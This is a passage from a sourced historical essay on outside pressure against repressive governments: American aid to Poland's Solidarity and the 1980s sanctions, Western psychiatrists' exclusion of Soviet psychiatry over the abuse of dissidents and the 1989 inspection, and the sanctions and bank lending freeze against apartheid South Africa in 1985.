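Donors had to take much of this on trust. An ordinary receipt could send someone to prison, so underground newspapers acknowledged payments in code among their lists of small donations. The film director Agnieszka Holland, who handled the grant for underground video, complained to the Americans that she was not a qualified bookkeeper and would not have taken the job if she had known she had to keep accounts.

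### What the money kept alive

Western money paid for every stage of the underground press, from machines and ink to writers and distributors. While Solidarity was illegal, its newspapers did some of the union's work by reporting industrial injuries and corrupt managers and naming families who needed help. Radio Free Europe read out extracts, so an article could reach people who would never see the paper. Czesław Bielecki, an underground publisher, produced a journal that criticised the police and had members of the militia among its writers. He also produced one for soldiers, written mostly by three lieutenant colonels.

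Money also protected activists against fines, confiscation and dismissal, the government's preferred punishments later in the decade. The endowment gave $90,000 a year to political prisoners and their families, in a programme its grant papers described as "a kind of insurance". Other grants paid for defence lawyers, banned research and secret lectures in private flats.

A report on one programme of $500 awards estimated that each award would keep a family of five for about six months. At that rate, the endowment's entire 1986 budget for Poland could have supported some 900 families for a year. That was enough to sustain a core of organisers and publishers, but far too little to buy the loyalty of a movement that had once had ten million members. *What Putin Misunderstands about American Power* (Domber, 2014) credits American money with creating "a kind of professional dissident class".

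Those who received the money thought it mattered. Konstanty Gebert, an underground publisher, told Domber that they "could not have done it" on their own. Recipients have reason to be generous to their donors, and we cannot observe what would have happened in Poland without the aid. But presses, ink and full-time staff cost money, and people who had lost their jobs could not have paid for much of it themselves.

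### Recognition, the Church and Western Europe

Jaruzelski wanted foreigners to accept that the Solidarity period was over, so their choice of whom to deal with became political. Kirkland claimed that a senior State Department official asked him to recognise the government-run union created to replace Solidarity. He refused, and the AFL-CIO treated the Brussels office as Solidarity's legitimate representative abroad.

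The unions also took their case to the International Labour Organization, the United Nations body responsible for workers' rights, which appointed a commission of inquiry. Chenoweth (2011), in *AFL-CIO Support for Solidarity*, writes that Poland refused to admit the commission, which published a damning report anyway. The inquiry did not give outsiders access, but he argues that the report made it harder for Western governments to drop Solidarity's legalisation from their demands. Chenoweth acknowledges that he is a partisan witness, since he ran a committee that supported Solidarity and took money from American unions.

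John Davis, the senior American diplomat in Warsaw from 1983, stayed in contact with both the government and the opposition. He invited members of the opposition to his residence for films and meals, where they could also meet each other. By April 1989 the embassy knew Solidarity well enough to predict its landslide election victory, which few others did. When President George H. W. Bush visited that July, he met both Jaruzelski and Wałęsa.

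Official visits could serve as rewards. A British government paper reproduced by hkintexts, evidently from 1984, describes plans to send the minister Malcolm Rifkind to Warsaw once the embassy confirmed that Poland had carried out that year's amnesty. Western European governments were generally more willing than Washington to resume business. Jaruzelski turned to them for loans, and according to Origins' *Poland Takes Charge of Its Own Revolution*, a review of Domber's later book, he got some help but less than the country needed.

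The Catholic Church had a legal organisation throughout the country, which foreigners lacked. Its charity offices received Western relief supplies and, with them, hidden cash. The Church carried messages between the government and the opposition in 1986 and took part in the Round Table. But the bishops were also bargaining for themselves and did not always want what Solidarity's foreign allies wanted. By 1986 the hierarchy considered the American sanctions counterproductive and wanted normal relations restored.

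### What the sanctions cost

Poland claimed that it had lost $15 billion between 1981 and 1985. According to Country Studies' *The United States*, this figure included both lost exports and the cost of the West's refusal to reschedule debts and extend new credit. The estimate is Poland's own, and the country would have had trouble borrowing under any government because it already owed more than $25 billion and could not pay.

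The CIA's *Poland's American Offensive* (1986), a secret memo from the week after the amnesty, described a smaller direct effect. The American share of Poland's trade with non-socialist countries had fallen from nearly 10 per cent in 1981 to about 4 per cent in 1985. Restoring normal tariffs would bring little immediate benefit, because some Polish goods had lost their American buyers and others were too poorly made to compete. Warsaw hoped that better relations with Washington would make Western European governments, commercial banks and the IMF more willing to lend.

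Credit was therefore the strongest form of pressure available, and the United States used only part of it. Within a week of martial law, Kirkland urged Reagan to declare Poland formally in default, which would have destroyed its ability to borrow. The banks objected, and Reagan said the weakness of the NATO alliance limited what he could do. In January 1982 his government instead covered $71 million that private banks had lost on Polish loans. Kirkland thought this helped Jaruzelski pay for repression. He may have been right that a default would have hurt more, but it would also have been difficult to undo, and a government that expects no new loans whatever it does has little reason to release prisoners to get them.

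Poland could also turn to the Soviet Union for support. Soviet trade with Poland grew after 1982, and in 1985 the Soviet Union ran a surplus of nearly a billion roubles that Poland could not pay for. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce this support. The Soviet Union therefore bore some of the cost of the sanctions, though they also made Poland more dependent on it. The sanctions also gave the Polish government an excuse at home. Aloysius Mazewski, president of the Polish-American Congress, told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the government was using them as "a crutch".

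### Whether the amnesty answered them

In 1986 the Polish government released political prisoners, as the United States had demanded. According to the US embassy, it freed 244 between 22 July and mid-September, while the Church put the number originally held at about 300. Those who remained had been convicted of espionage, sabotage or terrorism. The CIA judged that the government was acting partly to show that it was meeting the American conditions. The agency also knew that the justice minister had told a Western interviewer that the Politburo disagreed over freeing Zbigniew Bujak, the head of the Solidarity underground.

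The same analysts were unimpressed, because amnesties had become annual events and the jails soon filled up again. Before the government announced this one, police rounded up about 3,000 activists and, according to the interior minister, told them their organisations no longer existed. The government said openly that the underground had lost its support, and Domber agrees that the government released the prisoners partly because it no longer feared them.

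The sanctions could still have worked if this explanation is right. Police pressure and public exhaustion had made it less risky for the government to concede, because Bujak was less dangerous free in 1986 than he would have been in 1982. A fairly mild penalty could then have been enough to obtain the prisoners' release, but only because the risk had already fallen.

American officials had also shown that concessions would bring relief. In 1984 they restored flights and scientific cooperation, while the Heritage Foundation (1984), a conservative think tank, argued that the amnesty was too limited to justify lifting all the sanctions. But relief given in advance could not guarantee good behaviour, as Bujak's capture two days after Poland won IMF membership showed. After the September amnesty, the administration kept the remaining sanctions for five months. One official told the Los Angeles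 Times that earlier releases had ended in new arrests and that Washington wanted to be sure this would not happen again.

The final decision also depended on what the opposition wanted. Wałęsa had supported the sanctions until 1986. According to the Origins review, Domber holds that Washington began easing them at the opposition's request and that Jaruzelski had made no substantial concessions. The claim about concessions is too strong if it dismisses the amnesty altogether, but in February 1987 Solidarity was still illegal and no real dialogue had begun. The AFL-CIO wanted to keep the sanctions until Solidarity was legalized and real dialogue began.

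The sanctions did not directly produce the legalisation of Solidarity, which came two years after they ended. They may have contributed to it by weakening the economy, and Poland still needed Western loans. But in 1986 CIA analysts expected further American relief to bring only modest concessions, such as a consultative council and another papal visit. They thought Jaruzelski was less likely to legalise associations outside party control, because these could grow into dangerous centres of opposition. The strikes of 1988 and the change in Moscow better explain why he eventually did.

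### Who brought the government down

Domber argues that American policy strengthened one part of the opposition but did not bring down the communist government. In his account, Jaruzelski opened talks because he feared that more strikes would lead to collapse and needed the opposition's support for painful economic reforms. The money mattered because it had helped keep Wałęsa's Solidarity intact, so the government could turn to an organisation with enough authority to try to calm the workers.

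Puddington gives the money a more direct role. He writes that Solidarity called the strikes itself, that miners would not have walked out without a strike fund, and that American aid was critical to that fund. Domber attributes the strikes to a younger, more radical generation of workers. If Puddington is right, foreign money helped create the crisis, whereas in Domber's account it helped Solidarity benefit from a crisis that others had started. Puddington gives no figure for strike pay. Chenoweth, who is just as favourable to the AFL-CIO, says the ultimate pressure came from inside Poland.

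The Polish historian Paweł Zyzak makes the largest claim for the unions, arguing in *Domino Effect* that the AFL-CIO had a "decisive impact" on the end of communism. He dismisses Domber's book as mainly the Reagan administration's official version. Zyzak shows that the unions pushed a hesitant president to impose sanctions and then to keep the most important ones. This is good evidence of the unions' influence in Washington, but it does not show what the sanctions achieved in Warsaw. The Albert Shanker Institute, named after an AFL-CIO vice president, supported his research with a grant.

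Other writers give Reagan the main role. Time's *The Holy Alliance* describes a secret 1982 directive to destabilise the Polish government through propaganda and other covert operations. The New York Journal of Books' *A Covert Action* treats Jones's history of the CIA programme as proof that Reagan was central to the Soviet empire's collapse. Jones makes narrower claims. He reports that neither the White House nor the CIA expected covert aid to overthrow Jaruzelski, and in The Spectator's *Reagan, victor of the Cold War* he says the programme was effective because Poles already saw Solidarity as legitimate.

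American conduct in 1989 is strong evidence for Domber's view, because a movement under American direction would have stopped sooner than Solidarity did. Davis feared that if Solidarity won too completely, it would provoke a coup or civil war. On 22 June he had dinner with several Solidarity legislators who had promised not to vote for Jaruzelski as president but dreaded what would follow if he lost. Davis worked out on an embassy matchbook how many of them would need to stay away for Jaruzelski to win without their votes. Bush then urged a reluctant Jaruzelski to run, and Jaruzelski won by one vote. In August, Solidarity won over two small parties that had always followed the communists, and it claimed the premiership. Davis cabled that restraining the opposition was "probably beyond our capacity now".

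The timing of Poland's transition owed much to Gorbachev. Soviet leaders had pressed Jaruzelski to crush Solidarity in 1981, but in August 1989 the American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, predicted that they would accept a Solidarity government as long as it was stable and not anti-Soviet. The Wilson Center's *Empowering Revolution* (2014), which summarises Domber's argument, says that Soviet reforms created space for change in Eastern Europe. Poland moved first partly because Solidarity had survived, whereas Bulgaria had the same opening but little opposition to use it.

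The most reasonable way to divide the credit is by stage. Polish workers built Solidarity in 1980 with hardly any foreign money. Foreign aid helped a smaller Solidarity survive between 1982 and 1988. Economic failure and new strikes then forced the government to negotiate, and Moscow allowed the result to stand. The Origins reviewer complains that Domber focuses on leaders and leaves out ordinary Poles until they vote. That is also a fair criticism of most accounts of the aid.

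### Choosing winners and discrediting them

More than 60 per cent of the endowment's Polish funds went directly through Solidarity channels, so Wałęsa's circle could decide which other groups received foreign money. Chojecki told Domber that access to American funds gave him a greater voice among the opposition in Western Europe. According to *How Reagan Helped Poland Overthrow the Evil Empire* (2019), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, the CIA refused to support Fighting Solidarity, a breakaway group that did not rule out violence.

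The charge that aid decided which opposition groups prevailed is partly true. Donors favoured moderates, who by 1988 were better equipped than their rivals to negotiate with the government. But Solidarity was by far the largest opposition movement before the money arrived, and donors also paid for independent publishers, lecturers and film-makers outside the union. Fighting Solidarity also received some help, since its weekly printed coded acknowledgements of shipments from an émigré agency that the endowment funded. Nobody can know whether distributing the money more evenly would have produced a broader movement or one too divided to negotiate.

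The government tried to make foreign support look shameful. In 1980, officials told Wałęsa that the AFL-CIO was a tool of the CIA, and he ignored them. Before the 1989 election, customs officers searched Bronisław Geremek, one of his advisers, and photographed $100,000 in cash that the AFL-CIO and Polish-Americans had given him for the campaign. The press covered the story heavily. The authorities let him keep the money, which he took as a sign that they expected to win. Solidarity's landslide a few weeks later suggests that the money did not much trouble voters.

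Voters might have reacted differently to money from the CIA. Davis barred the agency's officers in Warsaw from meeting Solidarity leaders so that the government could not call the leaders foreign agents. The agency also hid the source of its funds from recipients. Polish intelligence suspected by 1985 that the CIA was involved but never proved it. The secrecy protected the movement's reputation, but it also exposed people to a risk they could not consent to. In 1994 Bujak, then a member of parliament, angrily denied ever having accepted CIA money, although he could not have known for certain. He acknowledged help from foreign unions and private organisations.

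## The exclusion of Soviet psychiatrists and the inspection of 1989

Solidarity's foreign allies gave recognition to people whose government had outlawed them, whereas Western psychiatrists tried to withdraw it from their Soviet colleagues. In the early 1970s they began to learn that Soviet psychiatrists were confining sane dissidents as mental patients, and they eventually set out to remove those colleagues from the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), the international federation of psychiatric societies. The official Soviet society left in 1983. In 1989 American psychiatrists examined patients of their own choosing inside the Soviet Union. The Soviet government let them in despite opposition from the leaders of Soviet psychiatry, which makes it harder to attribute the inspection to the exclusion.

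### A diagnosis that outsiders could not check

A typical case began with an arrest for a political offence such as "anti-Soviet agitation". Investigators sent the dissident for a psychiatric examination, usually at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow. A court then held a brief trial in his absence and committed him to a special psychiatric hospital run by the Interior Ministry. According to Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*, which covers events up to March 1990, this suited the police because prosecutors did not have to prove a case, hospital staff could control the prisoner with drugs, and nobody had to set a date for his release.

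Psychiatrists diagnosed many dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a category developed by Andrei Snezhnevsky, who dominated Soviet psychiatry for almost forty years. He taught that schizophrenia could begin with mild symptoms and worsen only later. A patient might therefore behave almost normally, and a visitor who found the patient sane could not disprove the diagnosis. Van Voren's *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011) lists "reform delusions", "struggle for the truth" and "perseverance" among the possible symptoms. Complaints about treatment could also count as symptoms. At a 1983 hearing, published as the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union* (1984), a US official said doctors had written of the dissident Vladimir Borisov that "he takes the hospital for a concentration camp and the doctors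 for sadists".

Soviet psychiatrists could present such cases as part of a real disagreement between schools. *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes how Western psychiatrists in the 1960s and 1970s were limiting schizophrenia to its most severe forms while the Moscow school was widening it. In a World Health Organization study, a computer program moved schizophrenia cases from Moscow into non-psychotic categories far more often than cases from any other country. This was good evidence that Moscow psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia too freely, but it could not show that a particular dissident was sane.

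To check a diagnosis, outsiders needed the patient and the file, and the Soviet authorities held both. Soviet psychiatrists could not help much, because a lower-ranking clinic had to accept a diagnosis from a higher one. When the police arrested General Pyotr Grigorenko in Tashkent, a local professor found him sane. The authorities then flew him to Moscow, where the Serbsky Institute declared him mentally ill. Western psychiatrists could read the forensic reports on Grigorenko and five other activists only because the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky got copies to the Western press in 1971.

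The most telling evidence came from Anatoly Koryagin, a Soviet psychiatrist who secretly examined 17 victims or likely victims. He noticed that their time in hospital matched the prison terms they would otherwise have served, about three years for those accused of slandering the state and seven or more for those accused of anti-Soviet agitation. The sample was small, but the length of treatment for an illness should not depend on the criminal charge. Koryagin served six years of a fourteen-year sentence for this work.

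Before 1986, Human Rights Watch knew of 200 to 300 political prisoners in psychiatric detention at any one time. *Political Abuse of Psychiatry* (van Voren, 2009) estimates that psychiatric hospitals held about a third of all Soviet political prisoners. Robert van Voren helped found and led the main campaign group, the International Association on the Political Use of Psychiatry, whose archive held over a thousand names. He believes the total ran into thousands, mostly people who had merely quarrelled with local officials and whom the dissidents never heard about.

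### Censure and withdrawal

The WPA censured the official Soviet society at its 1977 congress in Honolulu. Soviet leaders were concerned enough to send Snezhnevsky, Georgy Morozov of the Serbsky Institute and several others to meetings in West Germany, Switzerland, East Germany and Hungary. According to an internal report in the Bukovsky Archive's *World Psychiatric Congress* (2017), they explained "the real nature of events" to foreign colleagues and gave a press conference in Geneva. But no hospital allowed outside inspection. The WPA also set up a procedure for reviewing complaints in 1977 but hardly used it. Western psychiatric societies sent Moscow lists of patients and asked for the records that justified holding them. After long negotiations, they received a few superficial case summaries.

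By the early 1980s, the American Psychiatric Association and Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists favoured expelling the Soviet society from the World Psychiatric Association (WPA). In January 1983, six months before the WPA was to meet in Vienna, the Soviet society resigned, complaining of a "slanderous campaign". In his review of *Cold War in Psychiatry* (2011), Paul Appelbaum notes that the outcome of a vote had been uncertain because the WPA's leaders and many national societies feared splitting world psychiatry. The resignation suggests that Moscow expected to lose. It also meant that the WPA no longer had a Soviet member society to question.

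### Helsinki and the boomerang pattern

Psychiatrists were only one of the groups pressing Moscow. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and almost every European state had signed the Helsinki Final Act, accepting Europe's borders and promising to respect human rights. The Act was not legally binding, but it gave governments grounds for questioning one another about how they treated their own citizens, and they could do so at its review conferences.

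Soviet activists took the promises literally and formed the Moscow Helsinki Group in 1976 to record violations. An offshoot, the Working Commission to Investigate the Use of Psychiatry for Political Purposes, began work in January 1977, and Koryagin examined patients for it. The authorities eventually imprisoned its members, and it ceased to exist in July 1981. By then it had passed names and diagnoses to the West, where campaigners, the US Congress and psychiatric societies took up the cases. American diplomats raised psychiatric abuse at the review conference in Madrid.

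The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink call this the boomerang pattern. Insiders whose government will not listen send information to allies abroad. The allies press their own governments and international bodies, which then press the insiders' government. In this case, a professional association was one of the bodies that pressed the Soviet government.

Outside pressure protects people whose names get out. *The current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (Reddaway, 1989) describes the case of Yu. I. Sobolev, a former timber-yard director unknown in the West. Shortly before the March 1989 elections, a local party secretary telephoned the police to complain about Sobolev's ideas. The police telephoned a psychiatrist, who ordered Sobolev's confinement without seeing him. Peter Reddaway, a political scientist and veteran of the campaign, suspected that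 Moscow had told local officials to avoid criminal commitments in political cases and to release anyone whose case leaked. If he was right, officials had responded to Western pressure by becoming more discreet as well as more lenient.

### The terms of the visit

State Department officials, psychiatrists and lawyers spent more than a year negotiating the inspection. The Soviet side refused to have the APA as a formal partner but allowed its members to join an official delegation. In late February 1989 a team of 26 arrived, including psychiatrists, forensic experts and specialists on the Soviet Union.

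| Subject | Terms | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | The delegation chose them and sent a list of 37 in advance | Soviet authorities discharged 17 before or during the visit |
| Hospitals | The delegation chose four, a week before arriving | It entered all four, but some patients had received warnings not to criticise them |
| Interviews | On neutral premises, on videotape, with American interpreters | Officials discouraged a few patients from taking part |
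| Records | The delegation could see and copy files | Files arrived late and some were incomplete |
| Publication | The report and the Soviet reply would appear together | The report appeared in July, but no Soviet publisher had printed it by March 1990 |

The patients' names came from Amnesty International, the US National Academy of Sciences, van Voren's association and the State Department. Psychiatric News' *Historic Visit Documented Abuses, Led to Psychiatric System Reform* (2010) describes how three teams, each with a Russian-speaking psychiatrist, interviewed discharged patients in a hotel room and brought those still detained to a single Moscow hospital. They also interviewed relatives where they could and took urine samples. *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* notes that two of the four hospitals visited outside Moscow were special hospitals. Staff had little time to prepare the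 hospitals because they were given short notice.

Control over the list was very valuable, but the Americans sometimes used it badly. The State Department pressed the APA to add people whose cases nobody had verified. One had died and another had emigrated, which embarrassed the delegation.

### What the delegation found

The Americans examined 27 people, 15 of them in hospital and 12 discharged. Soviet doctors had diagnosed 24 of the 27 with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder. The delegation found a severe psychotic disorder in nine, all of them still in hospital and most of them named by the State Department. At least five of the other hospital patients had no mental disorder. Nine of the 12 discharged patients showed no sign of ever having had a mental disorder, and the other three had mild symptoms that would not normally justify compulsory treatment in the West.

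Darrel Regier, who directed the scientific work, called the 17 discharges "the most miraculous recovery from mental illness ever visited upon a country". The discharges are probably more informative than the examinations, because the Soviet authorities decided on them before any American had given a diagnosis.

The delegation also confirmed that doctors had given antipsychotic drugs for "delusions of reformism" and "anti-Soviet thoughts", and had punished patients with sulfazine, an injection that causes fever and severe pain. It concluded that most of the 27 had lost their liberty for political reasons and that past abuse had been systematic. However, campaigners already suspected that these people were political prisoners, so the results do not show how common abuse was among Soviet patients in general. The delegation also could not establish whether abuse was continuing on the same scale,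 because it had come to review old cases.

### Where access failed

The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Mainly Cooperative in Probe of Mental Hospitals, U.S. Team Says* reported that the U.S. delegates, at a press conference in Moscow, praised their hosts for letting them into the hospitals the delegates had picked. Loren Roth, the leading psychiatrist, said that records had arrived late and that officials had discouraged patients from talking. Yury Reshetov of the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that a single patient's file could be as tall as a man, and that his government had opened Chernyakhovsk, a region normally closed to foreigners, "in just a few minutes".

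By July, Roth was speaking of "significant procedural obstacles", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*. Reddaway told Congress that patients in the special hospitals at Kazan and Chernyakhovsk said they had been threatened with punishment if they criticised conditions. He also said that two young psychiatrists in Kazan came to the delegation's hotel to describe what the hospital had concealed, and that the hospital's deputy director physically threw them out. The Foreign Ministry could order the hospitals to admit the delegation, but hospital managers still had power over patients and staff.

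The Americans partly undermined the inspection themselves. The State Department had the APA agree to keep quiet until the report was ready, and similar terms matter when AI companies admit outside evaluators. The delegation expected to finish the report in four to six weeks but took until July. Meanwhile, Soviet officials claimed to have passed the inspection, and in May the WPA's executive committee arranged provisional membership for Soviet psychiatrists. Many national societies decided how to vote on readmission before they could read the findings.

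### Readmission in Athens

The WPA met in Athens in October 1989. Reshetov, who effectively ran the Soviet delegation, first conceded only that abuse "could have taken place". Western doctors told him to acknowledge it or stay out. He then accepted a statement that past political conditions had created an environment in which psychiatric abuse occurred, including for political reasons. The Soviet psychiatrists were not in the room when he agreed to it. Their society also withdrew in writing its 1983 accusation of slander, which helped win over the British.

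The members readmitted the society by 291 votes to 45, with 19 abstentions. They required a WPA inspection within a year and agreed to hold a special meeting on suspending the society if the inspectors found continuing political abuse. Most Soviet newspapers left out these conditions, and doctors learned of them from the liberal *Moscow News*, the Voice of America and Radio Liberty. Within days a Soviet delegate faxed the WPA asking it to change "occurred" to "may have occurred", but it refused.

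In March 1990 members of van Voren's association went to Moscow to follow up new allegations. Activists gave them an appeal in which 17 inmates of the Sychevka hospital described brutality and the use of drugs as punishment. The hospital had passed from the Interior Ministry to the Health Ministry in January 1989, but judging by the appeal, little else had changed. The WPA's own inspection was due by October 1990 but did not take place until 1991, and the Soviet Union broke up that December. Van Voren thinks the Soviet side largely ignored the conditions of readmission. Appelbaum writes that the political use of psychiatry waned after the breakup, when the state that had ordered it no longer existed.

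### Did exclusion win the access?

For five years after the resignation, exclusion from the WPA did not persuade the leaders of Soviet psychiatry to give way. In January 1988, Morozov was still demanding that the WPA change its voting system before his society would return, and Health Ministry officials wanted an apology.

The Soviet government had other reasons to act. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better economic ties with the West, and the issue of releasing political prisoners had become an obstacle to concluding the Helsinki review conference in Vienna. Reddaway thought the Foreign Ministry had pressed for psychiatric reform because abuse was damaging the country's image, and that the Kremlin had forced the psychiatrists to accept the visit. The authorities had also quietly released about 70 activists from psychiatric detention in 1986 and 1987, before the inspection. Appelbaum likewise concludes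 that political change in the Soviet Union mattered more than the politics of psychiatry.

*Glasnost in Psychiatry*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, explains the invitation differently. It argues that Soviet psychiatrists must have sincerely believed the dissidents were ill, since they would otherwise have warned the government against inviting foreign experts. Some probably believed it, but the leading psychiatrists objected to the visit, so their sincerity cannot explain the invitation.

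Exclusion still affected what Gorbachev's government had to offer. A ministry that wanted to show improvement could point to readmission as proof, and even the societies most opposed to readmission had said what would change their minds. The link is clearest in Athens, where acknowledging abuse was an explicit condition of membership. Around the time of the congress, the authorities also released four of the five patients they had kept holding for months after the Americans found them sane. The exclusion therefore explains the acknowledgement and some late releases better than it explains the inspection, which probably required a government already looking for concessions to make.

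Control of Soviet psychiatry barely changed. Morozov had given up the presidency of the Soviet society in 1988, but his deputy succeeded him, and Morozov still ran the Serbsky Institute. Human Rights Watch complained that readmission had largely removed the incentive to reform. Reddaway estimated that perhaps a tenth of the necessary reform had taken place, and thought the rest depended on removing the men in charge.

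### The case for staying in contact

Opponents of expulsion made the serious argument that psychiatrists who no longer attend the same congresses cannot question one another's diagnoses, and that a profession isolated from criticism may drift further from practice elsewhere. Schacht (2023), in *„Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …“*, traces how the concept of sluggish schizophrenia grew out of lively international exchange in the early twentieth century and then changed its meaning in an isolated Soviet psychiatry. Many ordinary practitioners seem to have applied the diagnosis in good faith. Ada Korotenko, a Ukrainian psychiatrist who re-examined sixty former victims in the 1990s, found friends' names under the original diagnoses and realised that she could have made the same diagnoses herself.

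But WPA membership had given such people little contact with foreigners in the first place. Van Voren complains in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia* (2021) that a small official elite monopolised all dealings with foreigners. The Lenin Library in Moscow kept much of the Western psychiatric literature in a closed collection. Exclusion did not end contact for senior officials either. In May 1989, while the Soviet society was still outside the WPA, a group of American psychiatrists invited the Health Ministry's chief psychiatrist, Alexander Churkin, to the APA's annual convention as an honoured guest.

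Contact seems to have helped more once it reached beyond this elite. Soviet psychiatrists visited the United States in 1990 to see how hospitals there worked. Regier believes the Russian text of the 1989 inspection report also helped a younger generation understand what had happened to their profession, though he helped design the inspection and is not a neutral judge of its effects.

The WPA had partly addressed this problem in Athens by also admitting the Independent Psychiatric Association, which critics of the official society had founded in Moscow in 1988. The Soviet authorities had refused its members visas, so they could not attend. Soviet health officials then helped expelled members form a rival group, declared it the genuine association and gave it the legal status they still denied the original.

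## Sanctions, credit and divestment against apartheid South Africa

South Africa lost foreign arms suppliers, lenders, customers, investors and sporting opponents as different outside parties cut ties at different times. From 1948, its National Party government built apartheid, a legal system that separated people by race and denied the Black majority a vote in national elections. The African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, called for sanctions in 1959. Apartheid ended in the early 1990s, and the ANC won the first election open to all races in 1994.

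People who disagree about whether sanctions worked are often talking about different measures. Most of the cost figures below come from Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*, a study for the US Federal Reserve.

| Measure | What South Africa lost | Estimated cost | How quickly it felt the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms and oil embargoes | Legal supplies of weapons and crude oil | No agreed total; heavy state spending on substitutes | Over years |
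| Trade sanctions, mostly 1985–86 | Some markets for coal, steel and gold coins | Total trade kept growing | Little visible effect |
| Banks' refusal to renew loans, 1985 | Short-term credit | Part of the $10.8 billion that left by mid-1989 | Within hours |
| Share sales by universities and public funds | Some shareholders in companies operating there | No clear effect on share prices | None detected |
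| Departure of companies | Foreign owners and new investment | Low sale prices, mostly a loss to the sellers | Over about three years |
| Sports and cultural boycotts | Matches, tours and performances | Mainly loss of standing | Over years |

### Embargoes and trade sanctions

The United Nations made its arms embargo mandatory in 1977. South Africa built its own arms industry and plants that turned coal into oil. It also bought oil secretly, most of which arrived on Norwegian and Dutch ships. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Suspends Debt Repayments* reported, as the 1985 crisis broke, that President P. W. Botha cited the arms and oil embargoes as proof that sanctions failed. But years of work had not produced a South African fighter aircraft, and local engineers blamed a shortage of skills. One Johannesburg consultant expected a ban on high-technology sales to raise prices by 15 to 30 per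 cent, because South Africa would have to buy through middlemen. He thought developing local industry was worth the extra expense.

In October 1986 the US Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which restricted trade and barred certain new loans. Commonwealth governments other than Britain's had already agreed to ban South African coal, steel and several other goods. Coulibaly finds that exports and imports kept growing despite these measures. The American rules even admitted lobster that South Africans had caught in their own waters, provided a foreign vessel had processed it. Protectionist lobbies had helped choose which goods to ban. Research by Anton Lowenberg and William Kaempfer, as summarised by AIER, a free-market institute, also found that the sanctioning countries' policies reflected domestic interests more than the harm they were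 likely to do to apartheid's perpetrators.

The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* argued that most producers had found new markets. The foundation opposed sanctions, but the trade figures support this claim. The figures do not rule out losses from sanctions, because exporters may have had to accept lower prices, and after 1985 the country needed to export more to repay its debts.

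### How banks cut off credit in 1985

South African banks had helped make their country vulnerable by relying on short-term foreign loans. In August 1984 the Reserve Bank, the central bank, raised the main lending rate to 25 per cent to fight inflation. Local banks could borrow more cheaply in New York or London for a few months, lend the money at home for longer and keep the difference. This worked only while foreign lenders kept renewing the loans. According to Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, debt due within a year rose from 49 per cent of foreign debt in 1980 to 72 per cent in 1985. The rand was also losing value, partly because the price of gold, the main export, was falling, so foreign debt that grew by about 39 per cent in dollars over those five years grew almost fivefold in rand.

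Foreign campaigners had unintentionally helped make South Africa's loans easier to call in. American banks kept lending despite years of protest, but to avoid attention they used loans between banks, which were not published and were usually short-term. By August 1985, 85 per cent of American lending to South Africa was short-term, compared with 57 per cent of British and 31 per cent of German lending.

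On 20 July 1985, after ten months of unrest, the government declared a state of emergency and detained hundreds of activists. On 31 July news broke that Chase Manhattan, a large New York bank, would stop renewing loans. The Press' *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985) reported that the rand dropped 11.5 per cent within hours. Other American banks followed in August, and British banks began to join them in the middle of the month. On 15 August Botha gave a major speech that offered Black South Africans no concessions, and the next morning the rand fell by 20 per cent. It hit a record low of 35 US cents on 27 August, when the government closed the currency and stock markets. Gerhard de Kock, the Reserve Bank's governor, flew to London, New York and Washington for help but failed to get it.

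Lenders behaved like depositors in a bank run. South Africa had to repay most of $12 billion within a year, which was more than its foreign reserves, gold and annual trade surplus combined. Suppose a country owes $12 billion and can raise only $4 billion. If banks holding two-thirds of the debt renew their loans, it can repay the rest. If banks owed more than $4 billion in total refuse to renew, it must default, and the banks that renewed will be among those left unpaid. Every lender therefore has a reason to demand repayment early, whatever its view of apartheid.

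Hirsch believes the banks acted mainly because they doubted they would be repaid, but he also notes that American banks, which faced the strongest campaigns at home, moved first. Multinational Monitor (1986) reported that four US banks, including Wells Fargo and the Bank of Boston, had announced they would not lend again until apartheid ended. Chase, whose decision had started the crisis, had made no such promise. Money was also leaving before Chase acted. In Papers Past's *Banks squeeze South Africa*, de Kock said 5.6 billion rand of short-term capital had left in the 18 months to June 1985.

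### What the government gave the banks

At the start of September, South Africa stopped repaying $10 billion of its $14 billion in short-term debt, by Hirsch's figures. Coulibaly puts the frozen amount at $13.6 billion. The country kept repaying loans from the International Monetary Fund, government-guaranteed debts and trade credits, which finance imports and exports. The freeze gave the government some leverage. In 1986 it twice threatened to break its repayment agreement if foreign governments imposed sanctions, but Congress still passed the Anti-Apartheid Act.

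Fritz Leutwiler, a former head of Switzerland's central bank, mediated between South Africa and the banks. In December 1985 Archbishop Desmond Tutu and two other churchmen urged the banks to refuse new terms unless the government made fundamental reforms. Fildes (1985), in *In South Africa, political change is now the price of credit*, thought the banks were already sending that message. But the banks would not say which reforms they wanted, only that reforms must satisfy Western opinion and relieve the pressure from campaigners.

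The government promised several reforms in January 1986, and Leutwiler said he expected it to carry them out (Papers Past, *Banker confident of reforms*). In March, shortly before the last part of the negotiations, the government lifted the state of emergency. The banks accepted an initial repayment of 5 per cent, or $500 million, and extended the rest at higher interest. Soon afterwards, the government imposed a wider state of emergency.

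This sequence suggests that the government wanted to please its creditors, but it also shows how little the creditors had secured, since lenders cannot easily claim a breach of conditions they never stated. In March 1987 the banks agreed to a three-year deal that required only $1.5 billion in repayments, and they apparently made no political demands. Hirsch attributes this partly to the new emergency, which had suppressed protest and muzzled the press. With less of the unrest on television, Western campaigners found it harder to keep up the pressure on the banks.

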